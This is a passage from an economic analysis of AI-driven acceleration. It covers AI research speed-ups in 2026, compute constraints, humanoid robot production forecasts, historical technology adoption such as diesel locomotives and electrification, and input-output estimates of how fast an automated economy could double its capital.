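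Forethought concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, which means a chip shortage would slow a takeoff only in its later stages. It gives a 10% to 40% chance that better software alone will at some point multiply effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) 100,000-fold in less than a year. This estimate is a judgement based partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help.

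### What the estimates support

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity directly, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They examined how computing power per employee changed as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. If labs buy much more computing power when its relative price falls, it is a good substitute for labor. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, high enough that chips would not prevent a takeoff.

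They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the lab's largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of each experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing became cheaper. Labs still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, which suggests that researchers could not do without it. Under this assumption, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would make a software-only takeoff very unlikely.

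The data cannot show which assumption is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab's research computing was always a third of its training computing. If the true ratio was constant, it would not matter that a third was the wrong fraction, but if the ratio changed, the assumption could badly distort the second estimate.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a better model must help researchers before progress can accelerate without more staff or chips. This avoids estimating the elasticity. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index. In recent years, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 1% more effort brings 1% more efficiency. On these figures, progress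 sustains its own acceleration if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% a point. They base it on a report from Anthropic's engineers that AI had made them four times as productive, and on the 16 points the company's models had gained since its coding agent came out in February 2025. They think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but they expect the gain per point to keep rising.

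The 15% threshold is uncertain too. One cited estimate puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year. Using that figure instead of threefold would lower the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. The available numbers therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration even at 2026 levels of AI assistance.

Better algorithms may also need more chips to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that most past improvements worked better in large training runs than in small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm helps only if the lab also has a bigger cluster to train on, so capability stops rising soon after the cluster stops growing. Some models of takeoff leave this possibility out. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies when AI can replace human researchers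 but does not consider shortages of computing power for training or experiments.

### Enough chips to run the result

A lab that discovers how to build a superintelligent system still needs enough computing power to run it. Burtsev defines "physical headroom" as the ratio of available to required computing power when software first reaches human level.

On Burtsev's assumption that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as human-level AI, infrastructure keeps up with software if

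headroom × growth in capacity during the takeoff ≥ 100

If capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, Burtsev's fastest takeoff, which lasts 0.45 years, requires headroom of about 65 at the start. A slower takeoff needs less because capacity has more time to grow. Over three years, capacity would grow almost 18-fold, so headroom of six would be enough.

Whether such headroom exists depends on how many copies the owner wants to run. If one human-level researcher needs one H100, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 had 1.7 million times the capacity needed for a single copy, but only 1.7 times the capacity needed for a team of a million. The first superintelligent system could therefore fit easily on installed chips, even if there were far too few of them for it to do most of the world's office work.

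Better algorithms also reduce the computing power a given capability requires. If they cut that requirement to a third each year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, the amount that capability could be used would grow almost eightfold a year, with better algorithms contributing more than the added capacity.

The time between model generations imposes a separate limit. Burtsev's model assumes that a lab takes six months to build an improvement into a successor and put that successor to work, and the improvement speeds up research only after that. If each improvement led to another twice as large, the extra progress could at most double every six months, however many AI researchers the lab ran. Shortening the cycle would raise that limit.

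### Research speed inside the labs in 2026

By late 2026, AI was doing a lot of research work. OpenAI reported in September that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. Until June, its agents had run for fewer total hours than its people had worked. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since records began in January 2025, although the company's computing power had grown a lot over that period.

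The agents still needed help, with people intervening at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also said that computing power limited progress, and that this limit might become more important as AI removed other bottlenecks.

In OpenAI's November figures, reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. Inference code determines how many copies of a model a chip can run, so the agents were weak at one of the jobs that would most increase what installed hardware can do.

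METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures the pace of progress more directly than completed tasks do. METR evaluates AI systems, and its staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

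This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but it has large gaps. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The scores cover well-specified tasks, at which AI may be improving faster than at open-ended ones. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusions properly.

The speed-up also doesn't show that a takeoff could happen on a constant number of chips, because Anthropic's spending on computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. A modest acceleration is also compatible with both sides of the argument about experiments. If AI quadrupled a lab's research labour, the formula with equal weights predicts 1.6 times the output at an elasticity of 0.5 and twice the output at an elasticity of 1. The predictions diverge widely only after labour has grown much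 more.

METR's report nevertheless changed some forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that the report implies a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had changed little, and even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

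They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They define this milestone roughly as the point when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. Simply extending the recent trend gives a date between July and September 2027. Extending the productivity gains researchers report for themselves gives mid-2028, and the group's full model, adjusted to match METR's figure, gives a median of February 2027.

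Lifland and colleagues say that METR's report influenced them more than any other source, so their forecast shares the report's weaknesses. If the true acceleration were 1.4-fold and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution would be about 1.3-fold. Several of their methods also use much of the same information about Anthropic, so the rough agreement between those methods is less reassuring than if they were independent.

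They also give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be able to automate all white-collar work. The number of chips would then determine how much of that work AI could do at once. If capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the world will have about 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. Those chips could do the work of about 440 million full-time employees at the middle estimate for the brain, but only 4.4 million at the highest.

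## Replacing machinery in the rest of the economy

By the end of 2027, the world's AI chips might do the work of hundreds of millions of people, but physical work also requires machinery. How soon AI can change physical work depends on how much of the necessary equipment is already in place.

Many AI applications run on computers and phones that people already own. Others need a retrofit, which adds new equipment to an existing building or machine. The rest need new machines.

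| What the use needs | Current example | Service life of the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Existing computers and phones | Coding assistants on programmers' laptops | Three to five years |
| A retrofit | A humanoid robot on an existing car assembly line | 15 to 20 years for the line's machinery, 30 or more for the building |
| New machines | Driverless cars | About two decades |

The service life for cars is calculated from the scrappage rate of the American fleet, and the other service lives are rules of thumb. A long service life mainly slows uses of AI that need new machines. It can make a retrofit more attractive, because the owner has more years to earn back the cost. It hardly matters for phones, since an old phone can connect to a new AI model.

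### Directing physical work by phone

AI could raise the output of physical work without robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes workers who carry phones or other devices with cameras and microphones, while AI systems watch their work and advise each of them in real time. AI could use the same data to find where a factory wastes time, or to coordinate many people on a complicated project.

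Forethought estimates that using AI to direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. Better instructions would double output per worker, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to two times as much as the average. Better management would triple it, because top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Office workers displaced by AI would double the number of manual workers by moving into manual jobs.

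The estimate is rough and probably too high. Top firms often have better equipment as well as better managers, so advice alone would not close the whole gap. Faster workers would also add little in some plants, such as chip fabs, which already run day and night and whose output depends on their tools. But even a doubling of physical output would be a very large change. Forethought expects the speed of that change to depend on regulation and on how well people adapt.

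### Adding robots to existing buildings

Humanoid robots are meant to automate workplaces without rebuilding them, because a robot shaped like a person can use doors, stairs and tools designed for people. In one of the best-documented trials, a robot from the American company Figure worked for eleven months at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The trial ended in November 2025, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). By Figure's count, which BMW has not disputed, the robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts and helped make over 30,000 cars.

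The robot logged about 1,250 hours. Working ten-hour shifts five days a week for eleven months would have added up to almost 2,400 hours, so it seems to have worked only about half of that time. It also did only one repetitive job. The trial is good evidence that a humanoid can do useful work in an existing plant, but weak evidence that it can replace a worker there.

Owners can refit a whole factory faster than they can usually build a new one. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, finds that fully refitting an American car assembly plant can take six to ten months. Ford converted its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Building a new plant outside China typically takes two years or more.

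### Buying new machines

Industrial robots, most of them mechanical arms, turn over faster than cars. Factories had 5 million of them at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed just over 600,000 during the year, while the stock grew by only about 410,000, so they must have retired roughly 190,000, or 4%. At those rates, the turnover formula gives a turnover time of a little over five years. (A robot's life is usually put at about 12 years, but retirements are low because factories bought most of their robots recently.)

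The federation doesn't foresee a sudden acceleration; it expects yearly robot installations to reach only 806,000 in 2029. But better software can improve some of the robots already in place.

The American car fleet takes roughly nine to thirteen years to turn over once most new cars have a new technology. But driverless cars could do most of the driving before they make up most of the fleet. If each driverless taxi covered five times the distance of a private car, these taxis would do 36% of the driving when they made up 10% of the vehicles.

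### How railroads switched to diesel

American railroads could get diesel power only by buying new locomotives, which makes them a good test of how much old equipment slows a new technology. According to Jovanovic and Yatsenko's account of Mansfield's *Intrafirm Rates of Diffusion of an Innovation* (1962), individual railroads took from three to more than 14 years to go from 10% to 90% use of diesels, with a median of eight to ten years. A later study found similar delays in ten other American industries.

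If a steam locomotive lasted 30 years and a railroad replaced the same number each year, going from 10% to 90% diesel would have taken 24 years. The typical railroad took less than half that time, so it probably scrapped many steam locomotives that still worked. Whelan's retirement rule predicts such early scrapping when old machines are expensive to run. Railroads also needed fewer diesels than steam locomotives, because a diesel spent less time in the workshop. *Technological Innovations* (1997), a study of the switch to diesel, notes that the total number of locomotives fell.

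Much of the delay came before a railroad switched to diesel. Jovanovic and MacDonald (1993), in *Competitive Diffusion*, point out that railroads were still buying new steam locomotives long after diesels came into use. The remaining life of old locomotives can't by itself explain these purchases, because the railroads had already decided to buy new ones. Jovanovic and MacDonald argue that firms used different technologies because learning about a better one was costly.

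Lack of knowledge was probably not the only reason, because steam locomotives were improving too. The most powerful ones went from 1,500 horsepower in 1915 to 5,000 in 1935 and later to nearly 7,800, according to *Economic Results of Diesel Electric Motive Power on the Railways* (1961). Railroads also had workshops, fuel depots and trained crews for steam, and buying a few diesels would not have let them do without any of these.

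### How factories switched to electricity

Electrification took longer because its largest gains required a different kind of factory. In the steam-powered factories that the economic historian Paul David described, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. At first, many owners just replaced the engine with a big electric motor, a fairly easy retrofit that left the shafts, belts and the rest of the factory as they were.

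Engineers later gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of lining them up along a shaft, and stop one machine without stopping the others. New factories could have a single storey and a lighter frame, since the ceiling no longer had to carry heavy shafting. A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps all its procedures is much like a factory owner who replaced the engine but kept the shafts.

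Electric motors provided about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and just over half by about 1919. Suppose that factories' power equipment grew by 5% a year, owners retired 4% of it a year, and everything they bought after 1899 was electric. Electricity would then have reached half of the total in about seven years. By this rough calculation, old equipment accounts for roughly a third of the 20-year delay, and owners' continued purchases of steam and water power account for the rest.

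The two causes are hard to separate completely. David stressed that replacing a serviceable factory was often unprofitable, so the long life of buildings also delayed the redesign of work. Fast-growing industries, which were putting up new buildings anyway, were early leaders in adopting electric power, which supports his argument. Redesign also had its own costs. *Technological Innovations* cites David's argument that the slow adoption of electric power came with an initial slump in output.

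The age of the equipment explains only part of the delay for both diesel locomotives and electricity. Firms could have moved faster with the machines on sale at the time, and a few did. The fastest railroads in Mansfield's study finished switching to diesel in about a fifth of the time the slowest took.

### Wartime conversion and the Shanghai plant

Whole industries have changed what they make within a few years when under enough pressure. Denain and Rivière compare how fast production grew before and after several sudden increases in demand.

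| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold |

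In World War II, car companies made many of the American tanks and aircraft. The US government stopped civilian car production in early 1942, which freed factories, suppliers and skilled workers all at once, and it promised to buy what they made. A private robot maker can offer to buy a car plant, but it can't order the public to stop buying cars.

Conversion also worked best where a similar industry already existed. The United States had almost no synthetic rubber industry to convert, and building one took four years even with enormous public spending. By contrast, workshops in Ukraine assembled small attack drones without large factories, and output rose to more than 2 million a year.

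Tesla's car plant in Shanghai is the usual example of fast factory construction in peacetime. The often-quoted construction time of 168 days counts only working days, which is consistent with the eight months Denain and Rivière give from groundbreaking to trial production. Even in China, a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months. Tesla had strong support from the local government and planned to make a car it already produced in California, with an established design and suppliers.

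Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, has none of those last advantages. Tesla is installing the robot's production line in a building in Fremont, California, where it used to make two car models. Elon Musk predicted that thousands of the robots would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of 2025. In July 2026, Interesting Engineering could not confirm that the new line had produced any robots. Musk told investors that "everything on the robot is new" and that no supply chain for it exists, which suggests that developing parts and suppliers for a new kind of machine may be harder than finding a building to make it in.

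### How fast robot production could grow

Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots of each type the world made in 2025, and how quickly production had been doubling.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

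They then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, making demand for them almost unlimited. They consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck. These estimates assume that human engineers and workers run the expansion, and leave out any help from robots in building more robots.

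Building factories would take up much of 2028 and delay the start of production. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that building these plants would take about 40,000 workers and running them another 40,000 to 120,000, which is not many for an industry of that size.

The scarcest part of a humanoid robot is the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns the fast spin of a motor into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Each robot needs 20 to 40 of them. If all the suitable reducers made today went into humanoids, manufacturers could build about 500,000 robots a year. Reducers are much easier to make than chips and need no cleanroom, so Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. That would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Robots with very dexterous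 hands might need three times as many reducers each, which would cut the number to roughly 2 to 5 million.

Humanoid robot shipments in 2026 are easy to exaggerate because estimates differ. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates of 19,100 and 22,000 worldwide, and a Chinese industry group's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026).

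Counterpoint, the firm that produced the estimate of 22,000, later counted over 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total for 2026 will be about 54,000. That is more than the 50,000 that Counterpoint forecast in August, according to 钛媒体's *机构：2026年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300%* (2026), and about 3.4 times Epoch AI's figure for 2025.

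Shipments in the third quarter were equivalent to 64,000 a year. To reach 5 million a year by the end of 2030, production would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year, and to reach 10 million, about 3.2-fold. Growth in 2026 was slightly faster than either. But tripling output from a few thousand robots is far easier than tripling it from a million, and by the time output reached a million, manufacturers would already face the shortage of reducers. IDC, which does not assume a sudden leap in robots' abilities, forecasts just over 750,000 humanoids in 2030. That is half the lowest figure that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable after such a leap.

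So far most buyers don't want humanoids for ordinary labour. Entertainment, research, teaching and data collection took more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, while manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, according to Counterpoint figures reported in 杨 (2026), *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. Factories and warehouses received about 4,000 humanoids in those six months, which is how many ordinary industrial robots factories install in two or three days.

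IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026) reports IDC's finding that research, education, performances and government data-collection centres accounted for 69% of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026, down from 83.8% in 2025. A rising share for factories and warehouses would be a better sign of the demand shock in Epoch AI's scenario than a rise in total shipments.

Even the high estimates are small compared with the world's workforce of roughly 3.5 billion. If 10 million humanoids each worked three shifts a day as productively as people, they would do the work of about 30 million workers, or less than 1% of the total. Robots would transform some industries long before they could replace most manual workers.

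### Whether organisations set the pace

If equipment explains only part of past delays, better machines might shorten future delays less than their makers hope. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than progress in capabilities will. They still call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and reject the idea that institutions should stay as they are.

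Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. They start from this delay and ask how far computer simulations could replace some tests and how regulators could work differently. The delay is therefore partly a choice. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay by two of them, compares AI to electricity and says that AI's use in some fields lags decades behind invention, largely for safety reasons.

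The history of diesels and electric motors fits this argument fairly well, but it also shows that organisations differ greatly in how fast they switch. If some railroads could switch to diesels in three years, the average delay is a poor guide to how fast a determined firm can move, and competition may force the others to follow.

AI might also avoid much of the delay by running new firms instead of changing old ones. A firm that AI had managed from the start would have no staff to retrain and no old procedures to protect. Once the firm had learned to run one site well, it could use the same method at all its others. The threefold gap between top firms and average ones suggests that better-run newcomers could gain a large advantage, at least where that gap comes from management.

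This reply is strongest for work that needs only computers, where a new firm can rent everything it needs. In physical industries, a new firm avoids the delay of reorganising an existing one but must wait to acquire equipment, because the existing firms own the factories, lorries and warehouses. If AI-run firms began with 0.1% of an industry of constant size and tripled their output every year, they would take between five and six years to reach half of it. A haulage firm growing at that rate would have to add two lorries each year for every one it already had. It could save time by buying a competitor's lorries or depots, but it would then have to retrofit old equipment.

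New firms also face most of the same rules as old ones, though they may push harder against them because they have no old business to protect. A drug company run by AI would still need clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues mention resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI.

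## How fast an automated economy could reproduce its capital

A new firm run by AI still has to wait for lorries, warehouses and robots, partly because people have to make them. Extra equipment is also of limited use today without extra workers, since a workshop that doubles its lathes needs more machinists to run them. If machines did all the work, factories could make both the lathes and the robots that operate them, and growth would depend on how fast capital can make more capital.

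The upper limit is the self-reproduction rate, the fastest rate at which capital can grow if its owners reinvest all output. Economists also call it the von Neumann growth rate. Growth near this limit would be an "industrial explosion". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the term for physical expansion in goods, buildings and infrastructure, as distinct from growth in GDP. Physical output and GDP could grow at different rates because machines would become cheaper as they became plentiful, so a tenfold rise in their number might raise GDP by much less than tenfold.

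### Three stages and a one-year doubling

Writing for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold. In the second, robots and other machines replace the workers, and groups of factories together make everything needed for more robots and factories, so no single robot has to copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things quickly, much as bacteria multiply faster than large animals.

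Davidson and Hadshar expect this growth to start later and be slower than any acceleration in AI research. A lab can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as it finishes training, whereas manufacturers would need years to build millions of units of a new robot.

They estimate the initial doubling time of an automated economy in two ways. The first compares what factories produce in a year with what the factories cost. In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to about half of what their buildings and equipment were worth, so they would need about two years to produce as much capital as they already had. Better management by AI might cut this by a factor of two to four.

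The second method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as productively as a person, would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Rapid growth would also require building new robot factories in a hurry, which is expensive, so Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to about one year because AI would replace the office staff whose pay is part of a robot's price.

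Both methods give a doubling time of about a year, but only after large adjustments based on judgement. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and say they have limited confidence in it.

They also expect growth to accelerate, because manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. They estimate from other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on, so the whole endless series would fit into six years unless something stopped it.

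Physical limits would eventually stop the doubling time from getting shorter. Davidson and Hadshar suggest a minimum of days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Animals are a weak comparison for an industrial economy because they grow by eating other organisms and don't have to smelt steel or make computer chips.

### What the input-output tables record

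A more detailed estimate comes from a 2026 series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. It uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, include electricity and ore. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), he used it in 1945 to project American steel needs for 1950, and the projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

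The calculation needs three facts about each industry: the materials and services it uses up, the capital it needs for a given output, and how fast that capital wears out. With a single industry, the formula is simple. Let u be the share of output used up in production, b the value of capital needed per dollar of yearly output, and δ the depreciation rate. The self-reproduction rate is

g = (1 − u)/b − δ

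Suppose an industry uses up half its output, needs a dollar of capital per dollar of yearly output, and loses 8% of its capital a year. Its capital can grow at a rate of 0.42 a year and double in about 20 months. (The rates in this section are continuous, so 0.42 means growth of 52% over a year.) If robots kept the same equipment running for longer and raised its output by half, the capital needed per dollar of yearly output would fall to 67 cents, the growth rate would rise to 0.67 a year, and capital would double in about a year.

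With many industries, x is a list of their outputs, and tables of numbers replace u and b:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Ax is what industries use up, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gBx is new capital. Households get nothing, because the aim is to find the highest possible g. The solution gives that g and the mix of industries that achieves it. In that mix, construction makes up about 20% of output, compared with 5% today, and machinery 17%, compared with 1%.

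The calculation replaces each industry's wages with the cost of robots and computing. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time employees by working around the clock. It also assumes that a server with eight H100s, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, can replace 130 workers. The figure of 130 follows from the middle estimate of the human brain's computing power.

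### Results with today's methods

The table shows how the growth rate falls as *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds each cost. Round-the-clock operation still includes stops for maintenance.

| Costs included | Growth rate at today's hours | Growth rate around the clock | Doubling time around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials and capital only | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
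| More expensive mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.0 year |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Consumption by households | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The main result is that an automated economy's capital would double in about 1.2 years if owners reinvested everything, or in nine months if plants also never stopped. The results don't depend much on using American data. Across 16 rich countries, including the United States but excluding two with distorted figures, doubling times at today's hours average 1.3 years when labour is free. Germany's is the slowest, at 1.8 years.

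These rates are possible because production in the model doesn't need workers, whose numbers grow slowly. Binder notes that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most investment only replaces old capital.

### What a construction lag does to growth

Equipment produces nothing while builders are still installing it. To see how much this matters, take an economy with one industry whose capital would grow at a rate a if new equipment worked immediately. Now suppose that equipment takes τ years to come into use. The capital added today is what the economy produced τ years ago, when it was smaller:

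dK/dt = a · K(t − τ)

If capital grows at a steady rate g, then K(t − τ) is smaller than K(t) by a factor of e^(−gτ). Dividing both sides by K(t) gives

g = a · e^(−gτ)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because the faster the economy grows, the more it loses by waiting. The table gives the solutions for a = 0.8 and for an economy twice as productive.

| Lag | Growth rate, a = 0.8 | Doubling time, a = 0.8 | Growth rate, a = 1.6 |
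|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months | 1.60 |
| Half a year | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.98 |
| One year | 0.49 | 17 months | 0.75 |
| Two years | 0.38 | 22 months | 0.54 |

Doubling productivity doubles growth if there is no construction lag, but raises it by only 44% if the lag is two years. Construction times therefore matter more as other constraints disappear.

The lag in the formula is about half the build time, because builders use materials gradually. A two-year lag therefore corresponds to a build time of about four years, similar to that of a gas power plant in the United States. Even if everything in the economy took four years to build, capital would double in under two years. The lag would have to be over a century for the formula to give growth as low as 3% a year.

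The full model behind the 1.2-year doubling time uses average lags of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Its growth rate of 0.59 matches the half-year row only by coincidence, because the model also includes the cost of more difficult mining.

### Starting from today's industries

An economy can't grow at its maximum rate until it has the right mix of industries, and the present mix is very different. Binder modelled the transition using a simpler table of 71 industries, without letting anyone's consumption fall below its present level. Energy output is the best measure of progress, because every industry needs energy and the energy supply grows slowly. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because both industries are small today, but power generation takes longer to expand because it is already large and needs a lot of capital.

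These are the results when plants run around the clock.

| Share of output invested | Average lag | First doubling of energy output | Further time to the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |

The most plausible combinations give a first doubling in four to five years. The second is faster because by then the economy has most of the heavy industry it needs. Investing more than about 70% of output hardly helps, since the makers of machinery and power plants can't expand any faster.

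Converting old capital does little to shorten the transition. In the model, investors could demolish offices, shops and houses and reuse their parts, but even perfect recovery of materials saved only a few months. The gain is small because people are still using most of those buildings, and a house contains little that a factory needs.

In the early years, the boom might make physical goods scarcer. Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, which would raise prices and could draw more people into factory jobs for a time.

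A simpler calculation suggests that the first doubling doesn't require a large initial investment. If Americans put 13% of output into a separate automated sector every year, total output would double in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it would still double in about twelve, because most of the automated sector's investment comes from its own output once it is growing.

### Choosing production methods again

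All these results assume that automated factories use the methods of 2017. Binder thinks the true rate would be higher, because firms chose those methods when workers were expensive and growth was slow. Letting factories choose again from existing and past methods raises the growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling time of four to eight months.

Some of the gain comes from leaving out things that only people need, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. More comes from using methods that need less machinery. American industry spent decades replacing workers with equipment, so a 1947 steel mill employed more people than a modern one but used less capital per tonne. If robots are cheap, the older mill can be the better design. Calculated the same way, the American economy's self-reproduction rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947.

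Firms would also choose shorter-lived equipment. If the economy doubled every year, it would be about a billion times larger by the time a machine built to last 30 years wore out, so the machine's later output would hardly matter. A cheaper machine that lasted five years would be a better investment. Even if equipment did last a long time, the capital stock would turn over quickly. At a growth rate of 0.59 and a depreciation rate of 5%, the turnover formula gives a turnover time of 13 months.

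This estimate is much less certain than the one for today's methods. Only 97 of the 398 industries in the modern table have close enough equivalents in the older tables. Anthropic's model Claude estimated how much cheaper and less durable each type of equipment could be made, and no measurements support those estimates. If only the best-supported changes are included, the growth rate is 1.12 per year, a doubling time of about seven months, but that figure still assumes that AI greatly shortens construction.

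### How well the assumptions hold up

The most important assumption is full automation of mining, power generation, construction and manufacturing, because the growth rate depends on these industries. Whether AI can also replace babysitters or lawyers makes almost no difference.

The model also assumes that a new plant needs as much capital per unit of output as the average existing one. But US capital figures are net of depreciation, so they measure what old buildings and machines are worth now rather than what they cost new. Whelan's work on computers showed that old equipment can do far more work than its remaining value suggests. If most equipment worked equally well until retirement, the average piece might have lost half its value while still producing as much as when it was new. A new plant would then need about twice the recorded capital, and growth would be roughly half as fast.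 Growth could be faster than that because new plants could copy the best existing ones, and because some of the measured depreciation is obsolescence, which wouldn't occur if technology stood still.

Averages can also hide a shortage of one essential product. The capital figures cover only about 70 broad industries, so chip factories get the same capital requirement as the rest of electronics. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* puts ASML's output of its most advanced lithography machines at about 65 a year, and argues that specialised suppliers would limit output even if AI did all the engineering. Binder, commenting online as djbinder, doubts that chips would hold back growth, because making them takes only a small part of the economy's capital, but admits not having studied this in detail.

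The assumption about how much computing is needed to replace each worker is another weak point. Binder wrote that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing would not affect growth significantly. But the revised figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion* show growth under round-the-clock operation falling from 0.79 to 0.46, before any lags. Estimates of the brain's computing power go up to 100 times the figure used. Binder accepts that computing costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth substantially, but expects them to fall quickly.

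The faster estimates leave out time spent on permits and time spent waiting in a queue, and count only build time. They count three months for a large transformer, although buyers have waited up to four years. Queues form when demand outgrows capacity, so leaving them out is reasonable once every industry is growing at the same rate, but less reasonable for the first few years. The model of the transition limits each industry to its installed capacity, but it groups transformers with many products that are easier to make.

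If permits are slow, firms can apply early, and a site awaiting approval ties up little capital. But a government can also refuse permits, and a ban on new power plants or mines would stop growth in that place.

Owners could reinvest much less than the maximum. Binder calculates that the economy would double every 20 months if they reinvested half their output. Binder expects competition to keep reinvestment high, since a country that consumed half its output would soon fall behind one that consumed nothing. This argument is plausible for rival states, but less plausible for shareholders who want income or voters who want higher living standards immediately.

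### Ore, oil and electricity

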